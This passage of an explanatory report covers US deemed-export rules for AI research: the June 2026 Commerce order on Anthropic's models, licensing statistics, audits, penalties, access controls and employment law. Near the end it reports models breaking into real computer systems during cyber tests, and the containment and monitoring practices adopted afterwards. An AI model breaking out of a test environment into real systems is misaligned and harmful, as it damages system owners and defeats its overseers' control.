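The 2025 rule set a published computing threshold for model weights, so a company could work out months ahead whether it might need a license. Lutnick named two models and published no threshold, and the requirement took effect at once. Mayer Brown points out that Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

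A short emergency order could hardly have given as much notice as a published rule, but it could have exempted employees from the first day, as the 2025 rule did. The second letter later exempted them for Mythos 5. Commerce has not explained why the first letter did not include an exemption for employees.

### The lawsuit

Anthropic got its models back by negotiating, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, sued in federal court in Washington on June 23. The American legal-technology company, which has employees in Canada, asked the judge to cancel the order and signaled that it would seek an injunction against enforcement, according to The Next Web (2026). The company said it had a contractual right to use Fable 5, which it described in its complaint as "integral to building and operating its platform", according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5,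 Mythos 5* (2026).

Legion argued that Commerce had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that access to a hosted model is not a release. It also argued that Fable 5 and its answers are protected informational materials.

The court never ruled on these questions because Legion dropped *Legion LegalTech v. United States* after Anthropic restored access, as Legion's lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Even if Legion had won, the position of foreign researchers might have remained unclear, because the case was about customers who use a model remotely. A judge could have found that those customers receive no export without deciding whether employees who work with the weights do.

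### Other AI companies

No similar letter to another AI developer appears to have become public by December 2026. This is only weak evidence that none exists, because Commerce does not publish is-informed letters. The Anthropic letter became public because the company announced it within hours and journalists obtained copies.

Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reported that on June 26, the day of the second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a short list of government-approved partners. OpenAI did this at the government's request, with no known license order. The request was consistent with a June 2 executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to show new models to the government up to 30 days before release.

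Asked at the July hearing what would happen if the next developer did not cooperate, Kessler replied that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's spread, and that companies are now aware of this. A developer that declines a request to delay a release therefore risks receiving a letter, which might cover its foreign researchers as well as its customers.

The *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, August 2026) warned that such uncertainty could lead developers to delay releases and customers to avoid American models. It noted that the share price of one Chinese AI laboratory on the Entity List had roughly doubled after the suspension.

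## How often licenses are sought and violations punished

Few companies apply for deemed-export licenses. In the only year for which auditors published both approvals and rejections, BIS approved 822 applications and rejected three. Penalties are even rarer, with Commerce fining 14 companies a total of about $2.3 million in fiscal years 2004 through 2009. None of these figures separates AI from other work.

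### What an application involves

Suppose an AI company needs a license before a Chinese biologist on its staff can grade a model's unpublished answers about producing a listed toxin.

A company applies online for one foreign person at a time. The Bureau of Industry and Security returns any application that names more than one, according to its *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024). The company attaches copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorization, along with a résumé, a technology control plan and a letter of explanation. It must also enter a dollar value, which can be $1.

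The letter gives the place where she will work, the ECCN of the technology, the form in which she will receive it and what she will do with it. "For research purposes" is not specific enough. The company must also define the limits of what it will show her, which is fairly easy for a machine tool but harder for a model's answers. It would probably have to describe the subject and level of detail it expects, and withhold any answer that goes further.

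The foreign national's résumé covers her degrees, jobs, research, publications and military service, and explains any gaps. It also lists her place of birth and every citizenship she holds. BIS uses this background to judge the risk that she will pass the technology on. Officials once told auditors that having family in the United States or planning to seek permanent residency counted in a person's favor.

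A BIS licensing officer checks the classification, the stated use and the recipient, and considers any advice from the bureau's enforcement staff. The Defense, Energy and State departments can each review the application and recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial. Defense sometimes consults the armed services or the Defense Intelligence Agency, Energy relies on its national laboratories, and the FBI checks its records if Commerce asks. A senior officer at BIS then reviews the result.

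BIS's general policy is to approve a deemed export if there is no unacceptable risk of diversion and the company accepts the conditions. But it also applies whatever policy covers the technology itself, so the biologist's application would get the stricter review for chemical and biological weapons.

#### How long it takes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took an average of 62 days to process a license application in 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. The statutory benchmark is 90 days. The 62-day average covers all license types, and applications for China have taken longer. In 2022 they averaged about 77 days, compared with 40 for all cases, according to figures from the head of BIS reported by the South China Morning Post.

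Some companies wait much longer. The US-China Business Council, which represents American companies that do business in China, surveyed 31 firms in July 2026. Two thirds had license applications pending for at least three months, according to *Stagnated American export licensing regime eroding competitiveness with China* (Zheng, 2026). Seven of the 20 firms that answered a question about other problems cited delays in deemed-export licenses. Some described rejections they thought unjustified, and trouble recruiting foreign nationals or staffing research projects. The sample is tiny and the council wants looser controls, but the survey is the most recent evidence specifically on deemed-export licenses.

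Even an average wait for a license could last longer than a safety test that has to finish before a model's release. A company might then give the work to someone who doesn't need a license, and that decision wouldn't appear in the licensing figures.

#### Conditions

BIS attaches the same standard conditions to licenses for Chinese nationals as to licenses for anyone else, though it can add others. The employee certifies in writing that she understands the license and will not pass the technology on without getting any authorization she needs. The company sets up procedures to keep her within the license's limits. Once a year it reports whether her job or immigration status has changed. The license is valid only while her visa and work authorization are, and she stops needing it if she gets a green card.

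Earlier licenses also restricted the work itself. In 2002 Commerce and the Defense Department had 12 standard conditions for licenses in semiconductors, computers and telecommunications. Some barred foreign employees from using high-performance computers unmonitored and from accessing technical data on advanced microprocessors. A limit on computer use would matter a great deal to an AI researcher, who may use such machines every day. Defense officials said that without the conditions they would have recommended rejecting many applications.

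### The licensing figures

GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) provides the fullest public breakdown of deemed-export licenses by nationality, though it is also one of the oldest. It analyzed Commerce's licensing database for fiscal 2001, when deemed exports made up almost a tenth of all the licenses Commerce approved. Chinese citizens accounted for 73 percent of the 822 deemed-export approvals, or about 600. Electronics accounted for 46 percent of the approvals, telecommunications and information security for 24 percent, and computers for 20 percent. The most common combination by far was a Chinese citizen working with electronics, at 44 percent of the total.

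The number of deemed-export licenses for China then seems to have fallen by about half. In fiscal 2002, the Bureau of Industry and Security approved 777 licenses of all kinds for China, and 40 percent of them, or about 310, were for deemed exports. Across all countries, it approved 8,735 applications that year, returned 1,826 without action and denied 206.

Returned applications make approval rates hard to interpret. BIS may return an application because it is incomplete or because the company didn't need a license. A low denial rate therefore doesn't mean that nearly everyone who applied got a license.

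GAO's *Export Controls* (2011) compared the number of foreign nationals covered by deemed-export licenses with the number approved for H-1B visas in engineering, computing and the physical and life sciences. Both counts cover nationals of 13 "countries of concern".

| Fiscal year | People covered by licenses | H-1B approvals | Licensed people per 1,000 approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 655 | 165,804 | 4.0 |
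| 2005 | 375 | 156,969 | 2.4 |
| 2006 | 452 | 185,243 | 2.4 |
| 2007 | 556 | 204,095 | 2.7 |
| 2008 | 572 | 193,821 | 3.0 |
| 2009 | 568 | 142,758 | 4.0 |

The public version does not name the countries, but two are fairly easy to guess. One, almost certainly India, accounted for 78 percent of the H-1B approvals, about 818,000, but only 444 people with licenses. Another, very probably China given its share in 2001, had about 149,000 approvals and 2,184 people with licenses, or 55 percent of everyone licensed. If both guesses are right, Commerce licensed roughly one Chinese national for every 68 H-1B approvals and one Indian national for every 1,800. Part of the difference is that Indian nationals could receive some controlled technology under a license exception that did not cover Chinese nationals.

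Computers, telecommunications and electronics still made up at least 80 percent of the licenses in each of those years. The categories follow the Commerce Control List, which has none for AI, and no published statistic appears to count AI licenses separately. A license for an AI researcher could appear under computers, electronics or, for the biologist above, the category that includes toxins.

More recent totals mostly combine deemed exports with shipments. A Commerce official said the government reviewed 5,064 applications for China in 2022, including deemed exports, and denied or returned about 26 percent (FH 2023, *US Reviewed 5,064 Export, Reexport License Applications On China In 2022*). BIS processed about 30,500 applications for all countries in 2025, but its annual report does not show how many were deemed exports. Analysts who want trade figures sometimes exclude deemed exports,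 as Georgetown's research center CSET did in a chart of license decisions for China from 2018 to 2022.

The Bureau of Industry and Security has also published separate deemed-export statistics in its *Deemed Export Licensing Archive*, which goes back to 2014. A later edition runs to 2022. Comparisons with the older counts need care because a license in 2001 could cover ten or more people, while an application can now name only one.

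A 2025 law requires Commerce to send Congress an annual report on some license applications, with the names of the applicant and recipient. The report will provide little information about researchers because, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025), it covers only recipients who are in an arms-embargoed country and also on the Entity List or a similar list of military users. It would omit a Chinese engineer in California who is on neither list.

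### What the auditors found

GAO has twice examined whether companies apply for deemed-export licenses when they should and whether they obey the license conditions. It could not quantify either because Commerce was not collecting the information.

For the 2002 audit, GAO interviewed staff at all eight Commerce enforcement field offices, 11 companies with deemed-export licenses and 15 that employed foreign nationals without one. Commerce had screened about 54,000 visa applications from abroad in fiscal 2001 and sent 160 leads to its field offices, but it could not say what had happened to all of them. It did not screen people already in the country, and at least 15,000 people from countries of concern switched to H-1B status that year for science and technology jobs. Many of them had presumably graduated from American universities.

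Commerce also rarely visited companies to check that they were following the conditions on their licenses. Officials said these visits were a low priority and some conditions were practically unenforceable, since their staff could not judge a semiconductor's feature size or monitor conversations between colleagues. GAO concluded that Commerce had no effective monitoring. Commerce disputed this, pointing out that it checked whether companies had submitted their control plans, but GAO replied that this only checked paperwork.

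By 2011 Commerce was screening far fewer visa applications. It reviewed 150 applications from abroad in fiscal 2009 and referred one for follow-up. Commerce told GAO that it now relied on leads and intelligence and that these produced better investigations, but it provided no documents to support this. It had started a program in 2006 to monitor license conditions and dropped it after 2007. It had also planned to contact about 300 companies and universities about deemed exports, but reached about 11 percent.

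GAO's visits to Boston, Los Angeles and San Francisco suggested that many small and medium-sized companies, especially in biotechnology, did not know the rule existed. Enforcement officials told GAO much the same thing. The 33 organizations GAO met were not a random sample, so the visits don't show how common this ignorance was.

Confusion about the definition of "use" technology also led to unnecessary license applications. On Commerce's advice, the National Institutes of Health applied for 37 deemed-export licenses. Commerce spent 17 months processing the applications before telling the agency that it didn't have to apply. Commerce read the definition as covering only information sufficient for all six listed activities, from installing an item to refurbishing it, so someone who learned only how to operate a machine had not received "use" technology.

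#### What has changed since

GAO recommended in 2011 that Commerce sample H-1B workers to find out whether their employers should have applied for licenses. Commerce agreed but never did it, and GAO eventually closed the recommendation as not implemented. GAO credited Commerce with improving its outreach, monitoring compliance with license conditions and screening people who change their immigration status. But it said that without assessing the risks, Commerce might be directing these efforts at the wrong companies.

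A 2024 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General, *BIS' Export License Approval Process Reduces Risk of Threats*, examined 76 of the 17,801 licenses that BIS approved for China between October 2017 and September 2022 and found that all 76 complied with the regulations. It criticized BIS's oversight of the deemed-export exclusion for advanced chips, which lets companies share technology without a license. BIS relies partly on companies to keep Chinese employees from taking chip technology to China, but has no program for assessing whether the companies' internal controls work.

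BIS told the inspector general that companies vet their staff, limit access and have their own reasons to protect valuable technology. It agreed to do more outreach to chip companies. BIS can use outreach to tell companies what they should be doing, but the inspector general had complained that it had no way of knowing whether they did it.

### The certification on Form I-129

Most Chinese researchers on work visas have employers who signed a statement about export controls. Since 2011, Form I-129, which American employers file to petition for a temporary foreign worker, has included a certification about controlled technology. The certification applies to petitions for H-1B workers, L-1 staff transferring within a company, and O-1A workers with extraordinary ability in fields such as science.

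The employer certifies that it has reviewed the EAR and the State Department's arms-export rules. It then ticks a box to state either that it does not need a license to release its technology to the worker, or that it does need one and will keep the controlled technology from the worker until it has the license.

The certification makes it harder for a company to say it had never heard of the rule. Ticking the first box without checking anything could also hurt the company in a later investigation.

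But the form doesn't require an ECCN or the reasoning behind the answer, so a company could tick the first box without having classified any of its projects. The answer can also become outdated, for example if a researcher joins to work on interpretability and moves to biological testing a year later. The certification doesn't cover people who don't need such a petition, including foreign graduates working on student visas and most short-term visitors.

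Counts of the answers would be useful, particularly for AI companies, but the government does not appear to publish any.

### Penalties

Of the deemed-export investigations that Commerce closed in fiscal years 2004 to 2009, 16 ended in penalties. Nine of those involved nationals of one country, which GAO did not name. In three criminal cases, all involving that country, Commerce imposed fines of $517,000 and barred one company and two people from exporting for 20 years. The largest fine in a single deemed-export case was $560,000, against a different company that had released technical data to a national of that country without a license.

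The best-known later case involved a Russian employee of Intevac, a California company that made equipment for manufacturing hard drives. Intevac gave the employee access to controlled technology, and the access continued after the company realized that it needed a license and applied for one. In 2014 Intevac agreed to pay $115,000 to settle BIS's allegations. Other companies can easily make the same mistake, because the employee must not have access while the application is pending, and BIS may take two or three months to decide.

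These sums are small by the standards of export enforcement. In July 2025 BIS imposed a $95 million penalty on Cadence Design Systems for exporting chip-design tools to a Chinese defense university on the Entity List. In February 2026 it announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials over chipmaking equipment. BIS has also fined companies for sending EAR99 items to restricted recipients. Alpha and Omega Semiconductor paid $4.25 million in 2025 for sending EAR99 power controllers and other parts to Huawei.

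BIS's prominent AI-related cases have been about hardware. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to send $2.5 billion worth of Super Micro servers to China through companies in Southeast Asia. As of 2026, there appears to be no public case in which BIS penalized a company for showing AI research to a foreign employee.

### Why prosecutors treat stolen AI research as theft

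The most prominent prosecution of a Chinese employee at an American AI company was for trade-secret theft and economic espionage, not for violating the deemed-export rule. Starting in 2022, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files about the company's AI chips and supercomputing systems to a personal account while secretly working with technology companies in China. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of each offense.

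Trade-secret law fits such conduct better because the secret doesn't have to be on a control list. Prosecutors must show that the information was valuable because it was secret, that its owner took reasonable steps to protect it, and that the defendant took it knowing this would harm the owner. Economic espionage also requires that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or its agents. An unpublished method for aligning a model could meet these tests even though it is EAR99.

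The two sets of laws also differ in who is at fault. A company that shows a Chinese engineer controlled technology without a license has usually broken the law, even if the engineer never misuses what she learned, while in a theft case the company is the victim.

Taking advanced chip designs to China without a license could be both a theft and an export violation. But for the export charge, prosecutors would have to prove the designs' classification and the license requirement as well as the copying, and they seldom need to if the theft is clear.

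The Ding case is weak evidence about whether companies comply with the deemed-export rule, though it shows that an employee with legitimate access can steal valuable AI secrets. A license for him might have required more monitoring, but it would also have authorized him to see the technology.

### Do the low numbers mean compliance?

Licenses could be rare because few releases need one, or because many companies fail to apply. Commerce defended the first explanation to GAO in 2010, saying that about 0.3 percent of ordinary export transactions required a license, roughly the same as the ratio of deemed-export licenses to high-technology visas. GAO replied that Commerce had given no reason why the two ratios should match. An H-1B worker may see controlled technology every day or never, so a visa is not comparable to a shipment.

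The rules themselves are better evidence for the first explanation, since the control list has little on AI methods. The unnecessary applications from the National Institutes of Health also show that some employers apply too often. And companies have commercial reasons to restrict access to their most valuable technology, although Commerce enforcement officials told GAO that many small and medium-sized employers had no means of protecting theirs.

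GAO found ignorance of the rules among smaller companies, and inspection is lacking, which suggests that some releases go unreported. The small number of penalties is weak evidence to the contrary, and so is the drop in leads from visa screening, because Commerce had almost stopped screening. An unlicensed deemed export is also hard to detect from outside because it leaves no customs record, and the people involved may think they are having an ordinary conversation about work.

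In most AI safety research, a team that has never applied for a deemed-export license probably never needed one. This is less likely to be true of teams that test models for help with biological or chemical weapons, where a single transcript could require a license and nobody may have thought to classify it. A large AI company with export lawyers is less likely to make this mistake than a small contractor it hires to run the tests.

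Reviewing a random sample of projects at AI companies would do the most to show whether the numbers are low because few releases need a license or because companies often release research without a required one. Technical experts would classify what foreign staff had actually seen and compare the results with BIS's licensing records. A cheaper first step would be to match I-129 forms with license applications, to find employers who said they needed a license but never applied. This would miss companies that wrongly said they didn't need one, so it could not replace the sample. GAO asked Commerce for a similar review of H-1B workers in 2011, and the need is greater now that AI companies hold so much unpublished research.

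## How AI companies control access to internal safety research

Anthropic's published access controls, and those the press has reported at OpenAI, depend on a person's job, project or clearance level, not citizenship. Both companies would guard unpublished research even without export law, because rivals and thieves could use it. A company must also consider nationality when it holds something that needs an export license, and it usually does this with a technology control plan.

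### What a technology control plan does

BIS requires a technology control plan with every deemed-export application and, according to its *Deemed Export FAQs*, looks for six things in the plan: commitment from management, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation. An AI company whose research is all EAR99 doesn't need a plan, though it may want one in case a project turns out to involve something on the control list.

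The plan deals mainly with the licensed employee's colleagues. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks companies to describe how they will keep the licensed technology from foreign persons not covered by a license or exception.

Suppose the Chinese biologist from the earlier licensing example has her license to grade a model's answers about a listed toxin. An interpretability researcher and a summer intern, both also Chinese nationals, work on the same floor without licenses.

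The company first sorts the project's material by whether it may be export-controlled. The model's answers and the experts' answer key may fall under ECCN 1E001, but the tables of scores do not. At the University of Pittsburgh, the export control office and the project's lead researcher write the control plan together. If the controls are simple, the office can instead use a short form that names the controlled item and explains how to avoid a violation. An AI company could also use short forms for simple cases and keep full plans for weapons-related tests of its models.

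The company also needs to record which staff are foreign persons and, for each one, their most recent citizenship or permanent residency, when their visa and work permit expire, and any license that covers them. Anti-discrimination law limits how it may collect and use this information. The record easily goes out of date, and BIS warns that companies often report "no change" on a license when the employee's documents have expired.

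Only named people can open the folder with the toxin answers, and the same limit has to apply to any meeting, chat channel or shared screen where people discuss those answers. Internal AI tools are easy to overlook. If a coding assistant can search every folder, the intern might receive a controlled answer by asking it an innocent question. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note on the June 2026 order that cut off Anthropic's foreign staff, the law firm Greenberg Traurig warned that employees can also reach a restricted model indirectly, through internal tools and automated agents.

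An apparently older set of standard BIS license conditions also limited a release to the minimum the foreign employee needed for the job described in the application. Under those conditions, a license to grade answers about one toxin would not have let the biologist browse the company's other biology tests.

The company has to check a visitor's employer as well as their citizenship. According to BIS, an American company may hire an Indian citizen who used to work for an organization on the Entity List, and it needs a license only to share technology that BIS controls for India. But if he is on sabbatical from that organization, the company needs a license to discuss even proprietary technology that BIS does not control for India, because BIS treats telling him as telling his employer.

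By the same reasoning, a company would probably need a license to show an EAR99 memo on deception to a Chinese professor on leave from a university on the Entity List. A graduate of that university who now works only for the company could ordinarily read the memo without a license. The guidance dates from before 2013, so the company should check the terms of the university's current listing. The *Sample Technology Control Plan (TCP)*, a template for companies with classified work, covers visitors and employees in one document, which would also suit an AI company.

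Much of the self-evaluation consists of comparing the list of licenses with logs of who opened which files. Training matters most for people who never handle a license application, such as a manager who invites the intern to a meeting about the toxin answers. Stony Brook University's *Technology Control Plans* says researchers should consult the research security office before they change a project's personnel, access, facilities or technology. AI companies could use a similar rule for researchers who change projects.

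Some legal advice would have companies restrict more than the control list requires. In *Foreign Talent, Domestic Risk*, Upadhyay (2026) tells employers to classify their technology, check each foreign worker's citizenship and restrict access until they decide whether they need a license. That is sensible for a biology test. But Upadhyay also says "certain AI model training parameters" may need authorization, without naming an ECCN. If the phrase means model weights, BIS had an entry for some of them at the time but did not enforce it. If it means training settings, they are ordinarily EAR99, and a company that followed the advice literally would keep Chinese staff from material they could lawfully see.

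The penalties explain some of this caution. Upadhyay puts the maximum civil fine under the EAR at about $374,000 or more per violation, and willful violations can bring up to 20 years in prison. Restricting access unnecessarily causes some lost work and annoyance, but export regulators will not fine a company for it.

### Access by role, project and clearance

Anthropic's policy page (2026) lists security measures the company was planning in October 2024, many of which it already had in place. They include several clearance levels, labels for sensitive data, and permissions for each role. These govern access to training techniques and settings, among other things. The company also planned research tools that would let staff work without direct access to the model weights.

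Access to the weights is tighter. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that a second employee had to approve requests for access, and that only company-managed devices could log in to the systems holding the weights. It also limits how fast data can leave those systems, so copying a file of several terabytes would take longer and be easier to notice. By August it had reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to weights or customer data, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

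None of these measures depends on citizenship, but tools that keep the weights on the server also prevent a deemed export of the weights to a Chinese researcher. The second employee's approval helps less, because that employee judges whether the researcher needs access and may know nothing about export licenses. The approval form would need a separate question about them.

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes risk reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months and gives a fuller version to all staff with "regular clearance". The policy also allows the company to cut passages from the fuller version for reasons that include export controls. American and Chinese employees with regular clearance would then both be unable to read those passages. Anthropic would not have to sort its staff by nationality, but it would be withholding the passages from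 some people who could lawfully read them.

Users of Claude Gov, Anthropic's line of models for national security work, need at least a Secret clearance, which excludes Chinese nationals. The government sets this requirement, and it would apply regardless of Anthropic's own policy.

#### OpenAI's changes in 2025

Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's internal secrecy comes from a July 2025 Financial Times report. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), the report relied on unnamed people close to the company.

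According to McKay's summary in *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, OpenAI had adopted "information tenting", which limits who can see sensitive algorithms and where staff can discuss them. While OpenAI was developing its o1 model in 2024, only people cleared for the project could talk about it in shared office space. One anonymous source said, "You either had everything or nothing." OpenAI later refined the arrangement. It also put fingerprint scanners on some areas and kept its most sensitive technology on computers with no internet connection.

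The same report mentioned "enhanced vetting of staff", a phrase repeated in OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The phrase could mean anything from calling references to asking about relatives abroad, so it is not evidence that OpenAI screens by nationality. OpenAI said on the record that it was investing heavily in security and privacy. It also said it was not responding to any specific breach, according to City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle*.

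OpenAI reportedly sped up the changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that OpenAI accused it of building by distillation. But distillation requires only a model's answers, which any customer can collect, so restricting access to internal folders does little to prevent it. The measures make more sense as protection against leaks, hacking and employees leaving for other jobs.

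American rivals are a large part of that risk. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left Google DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25 percent went to Anthropic, 21 percent to Meta and 14 percent to OpenAI, according to the data firm Zeki, cited in Fortune (2026).

OpenAI also halted some "internal activities" with a new model in August 2026 over fears about its hacking abilities, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news story posted by Rep. Lieu's office. The restriction was based on the activity, not the nationality of the people doing it.

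#### Secrecy and publication

When a company publishes less, more of its research is subject to the EAR. Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on AI models, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic in March 2025. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) recalls joining Google Brain, which later merged into DeepMind, because it was the best place to do research in an open environment. Willison, in *Career Update*, attributes the move partly to Carlini's frustration with the difficulty of publishing at DeepMind after the merger.

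The complaint was not about nationality. But once management can block a paper, someone has to check whether the team needs a license to discuss the results with a Chinese colleague, although the team will seldom need one.

### Why safety reviewers need wide access

Security staff generally want as few people as possible to know how an unreleased model works and where its safeguards fail. But to judge whether a model might sabotage its developer's work, a safety reviewer needs the failure reports, the transcripts behind them and often the model itself. People outside the project are more likely to notice something the team has missed. Under a rule like the "everything or nothing" one reported at OpenAI, they would see none of this material until someone cleared them for the project.

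Anthropic has shared some unpublished safety material fairly widely inside the company. It cut passages from the public version of a 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk because they could help people misuse a model or would reveal commercial secrets. It made the full text available to an internal stress-testing team, to "technical employees of Anthropic more broadly" and to METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models (Anthropic, 2025). It asked the team and METR whether the cuts were appropriate. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes much the same arrangement, with some outside reviewers due to receive the report later.

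Anthropic's description of who read these unpublished passages of safety research is some of the most direct public evidence on what a Chinese researcher at an AI company can read. Anthropic described the readers by their jobs and didn't mention nationality. But "more broadly" may not mean every technical employee, and the company could have excluded particular people. Most of the text was probably EAR99, but anything Anthropic withheld because it might be misused would have deserved a closer look.

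Under its July 2026 policy, Anthropic gives each final risk report, unredacted, to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version leaves out too much. If a report contained controlled know-how about a toxin, the company would have to make sure that every foreign person among the 200 either had a license or didn't need one. The policy's governance section does not explain how Anthropic chooses the 200 or what someone needs for regular clearance.

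Anthropic thinks that once AI can do the work of large research teams, a developer will probably need internal compartments, controls or monitoring strong enough to stop even its chief executive from getting around the rules on using its models. The company is also working toward what it calls "eyes on everything", which means keeping logs of all critical AI development and using AI to search them for security threats, including worrying behavior by employees.

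Logs let a company give more people access and look for misuse afterward. This can work for theft, since the company may catch the thief before he passes anything on. It works badly for deemed exports, because the violation has already happened by the time a log shows that an unlicensed employee opened a controlled file. A company therefore has to block unlicensed employees from controlled material, but it can rely on logs for the EAR99 work that makes up most safety research.

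Anthropic said in February 2026 that its protections for model weights were not designed to stop "sophisticated insiders", which it defines as people who have lasting access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. A safety researcher of any nationality could fit that description.

Security failures can also stop safety work altogether. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during tests in an outside evaluator's environment, which had an internet connection by mistake. The company paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own. It resumed them after asking evaluators to adopt several practices:

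- Run the model in an isolated environment, without internet access by default.
- Have the model look for ways out of that environment before the real test begins.
- Tell the model explicitly which targets and actions are off limits.
- Monitor each run live and end it if the model goes outside those limits.

Anthropic designed these practices to contain models, not to control who sees their answers, but the live monitoring might also help with export compliance. A similar monitor could hold back a detailed answer about a listed toxin until the company had checked who would read it.

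### Fellows, contractors and outside evaluators

Company policy can give people outside the permanent staff less access. Anthropic, for example, shares its full roadmap of planned safety work with all full-time employees and publishes a redacted version. This does not guarantee that a part-time fellow or an agency contractor will see more than the public does.

Fellows and interns may also stay too briefly for a license to be practical. BIS accepts applications for foreign students on training placements if their documents authorize the work. But in 2025 it took about two months on average to process an application, which is most of a summer internship. BIS may waive the yearly report for someone who stays less than a year, but that doesn't speed up the license. It is easier to give the student an EAR99 project.

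Contractors can have wide access to a model's answers. AI companies pay large numbers of them to rate answers, then train models on the ratings. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that about 50,000 contractors had used its models without the filters that normally block help with biological weapons, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This lasted from May 2025 to April 2026 and covered about 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable attackers the company plans for.

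This doesn't show that any contractor received controlled technology, and most of the conversations presumably had nothing to do with weapons. But Anthropic would have needed a license before any unpublished know-how about making a listed pathogen reached a Chinese national. During the same period, Anthropic's researchers needed a colleague's approval to access model weights. A company can therefore guard its weights strictly while being lax about who sees its models' answers, which the control list is more likely to cover.

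Outside evaluators often work from documents. METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February risk report on AI systems that automate research, and later updated its review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR received a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. Written answers are easier to handle under export rules than a live model because the company can classify them before sending them.

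Anthropic sets conditions for formal outside reviewers on expertise, candor and conflicts of interest, but not on citizenship. Reviewers may publish criticism but must keep matters such as a model's architecture, cost and size confidential. Anthropic will remove passages from reviewers' copies only to protect its legal rights or to comply with a legal prohibition, which could include export law. If a reviewing organization had a Chinese national on its team, Anthropic might have to get a license, remove a passage, or ask the organization to assign someone else to review it.

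### Effects on Chinese researchers

Yao Shunyu, a physicist, left Anthropic in September 2025 after about a year and joined Google DeepMind. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 percent of the decision to strong disagreement with what he called Anthropic's "anti-china statements", particularly a recent announcement that called China an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at the company would disagree with the description too. He did not explain the other 60 percent, saying that most of it involved internal information.

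Yao did not mention export rules, licenses or any project that was closed to him. Such restrictions might be among his undisclosed reasons for leaving, but nothing in his account suggests it. He described doing research for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and seeing it immediately affect the company's most advanced model, which suggests he had substantial access to core work. He also wanted experience at a second company, partly because researchers doing core work no longer write papers. One person's account is weak evidence about Chinese researchers in general, but it shows that a company's public position on China can lead staff to leave even where export rules have no apparent role.

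That position is company policy. The EAR do not require an AI company to call China an adversary, and doing so does not change what its Chinese employees may lawfully read. BIS also states explicitly in its guidance that the EAR do not regulate hiring. If a company keeps a Chinese researcher away from EAR99 work because its executives distrust the Chinese government, it is making its own choice, which the control list does not require. Under the June 2026 order, by contrast, Anthropic needed a license for its foreign staff whatever it thought of them.

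There is no public information on how many projects any AI company closes to Chinese nationals, or on how often managers steer Chinese staff away from a project to avoid the paperwork. Chinese researchers may not know either, since someone left off a meeting invitation can't easily tell whether the reason was her job or her citizenship.

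## What anti-discrimination law lets employers ask and restrict

To follow the EAR, an AI company has to know which employees are foreign persons and which country the rules treat each one as coming from. Employment law limits when the company may ask and what it may do with the answers. Pillsbury warns that the two sets of duties compete, and advice on one often ignores the other. Upadhyay's advice to technology employers, for example, doesn't mention discrimination law.

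A company can usually comply with both export rules and anti-discrimination law by asking about citizenship only when a person's work involves controlled technology, and by restricting only material that needs a license. A ban on Chinese nationals seeing safety research that needs no license would be much harder to defend.

### Citizenship status

The main federal law on citizenship discrimination is 8 U.S.C. § 1324b, part of the Immigration and Nationality Act. As printed in the U.S. Code (2020), it forbids employers with more than three employees from discriminating by citizenship status in hiring or firing. But this rule covers only "protected individuals", who are US citizens and nationals, most green card holders, refugees and people granted asylum.

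A Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa is not a protected individual. Under § 1324b, a company may therefore turn her down because of her immigration status, but it may not turn down a Chinese citizen with a green card for that reason. (The company may prefer a US citizen to a noncitizen if the two are equally qualified.)

The protection against citizenship discrimination in § 1324b fits the EAR fairly well, because the EAR's definition of a foreign person is based partly on that section. Nobody covered by this protection needs a deemed-export license, so a company has no export-control reason to reject them.

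The two laws differ on some green card holders. A permanent resident loses the § 1324b protection if she doesn't apply for US citizenship within six months of becoming eligible. Some Chinese researchers may put off applying because China does not recognize dual citizenship. They still need no export license, but they can't use § 1324b to challenge a company that rejects them over their citizenship.

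Section 1324b allows citizenship discrimination when a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A contract for classified work can meet this test. An export license requirement seldom will, because it restricts what a company may show someone, not whom it may hire.

The section does not cover everyday work assignments, so barring a current employee from one project would not ordinarily violate it. But a judge who finds that a company broke the law in hiring or firing can also order the company to lift restrictions on an employee's assignments.

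### National origin, race and California law

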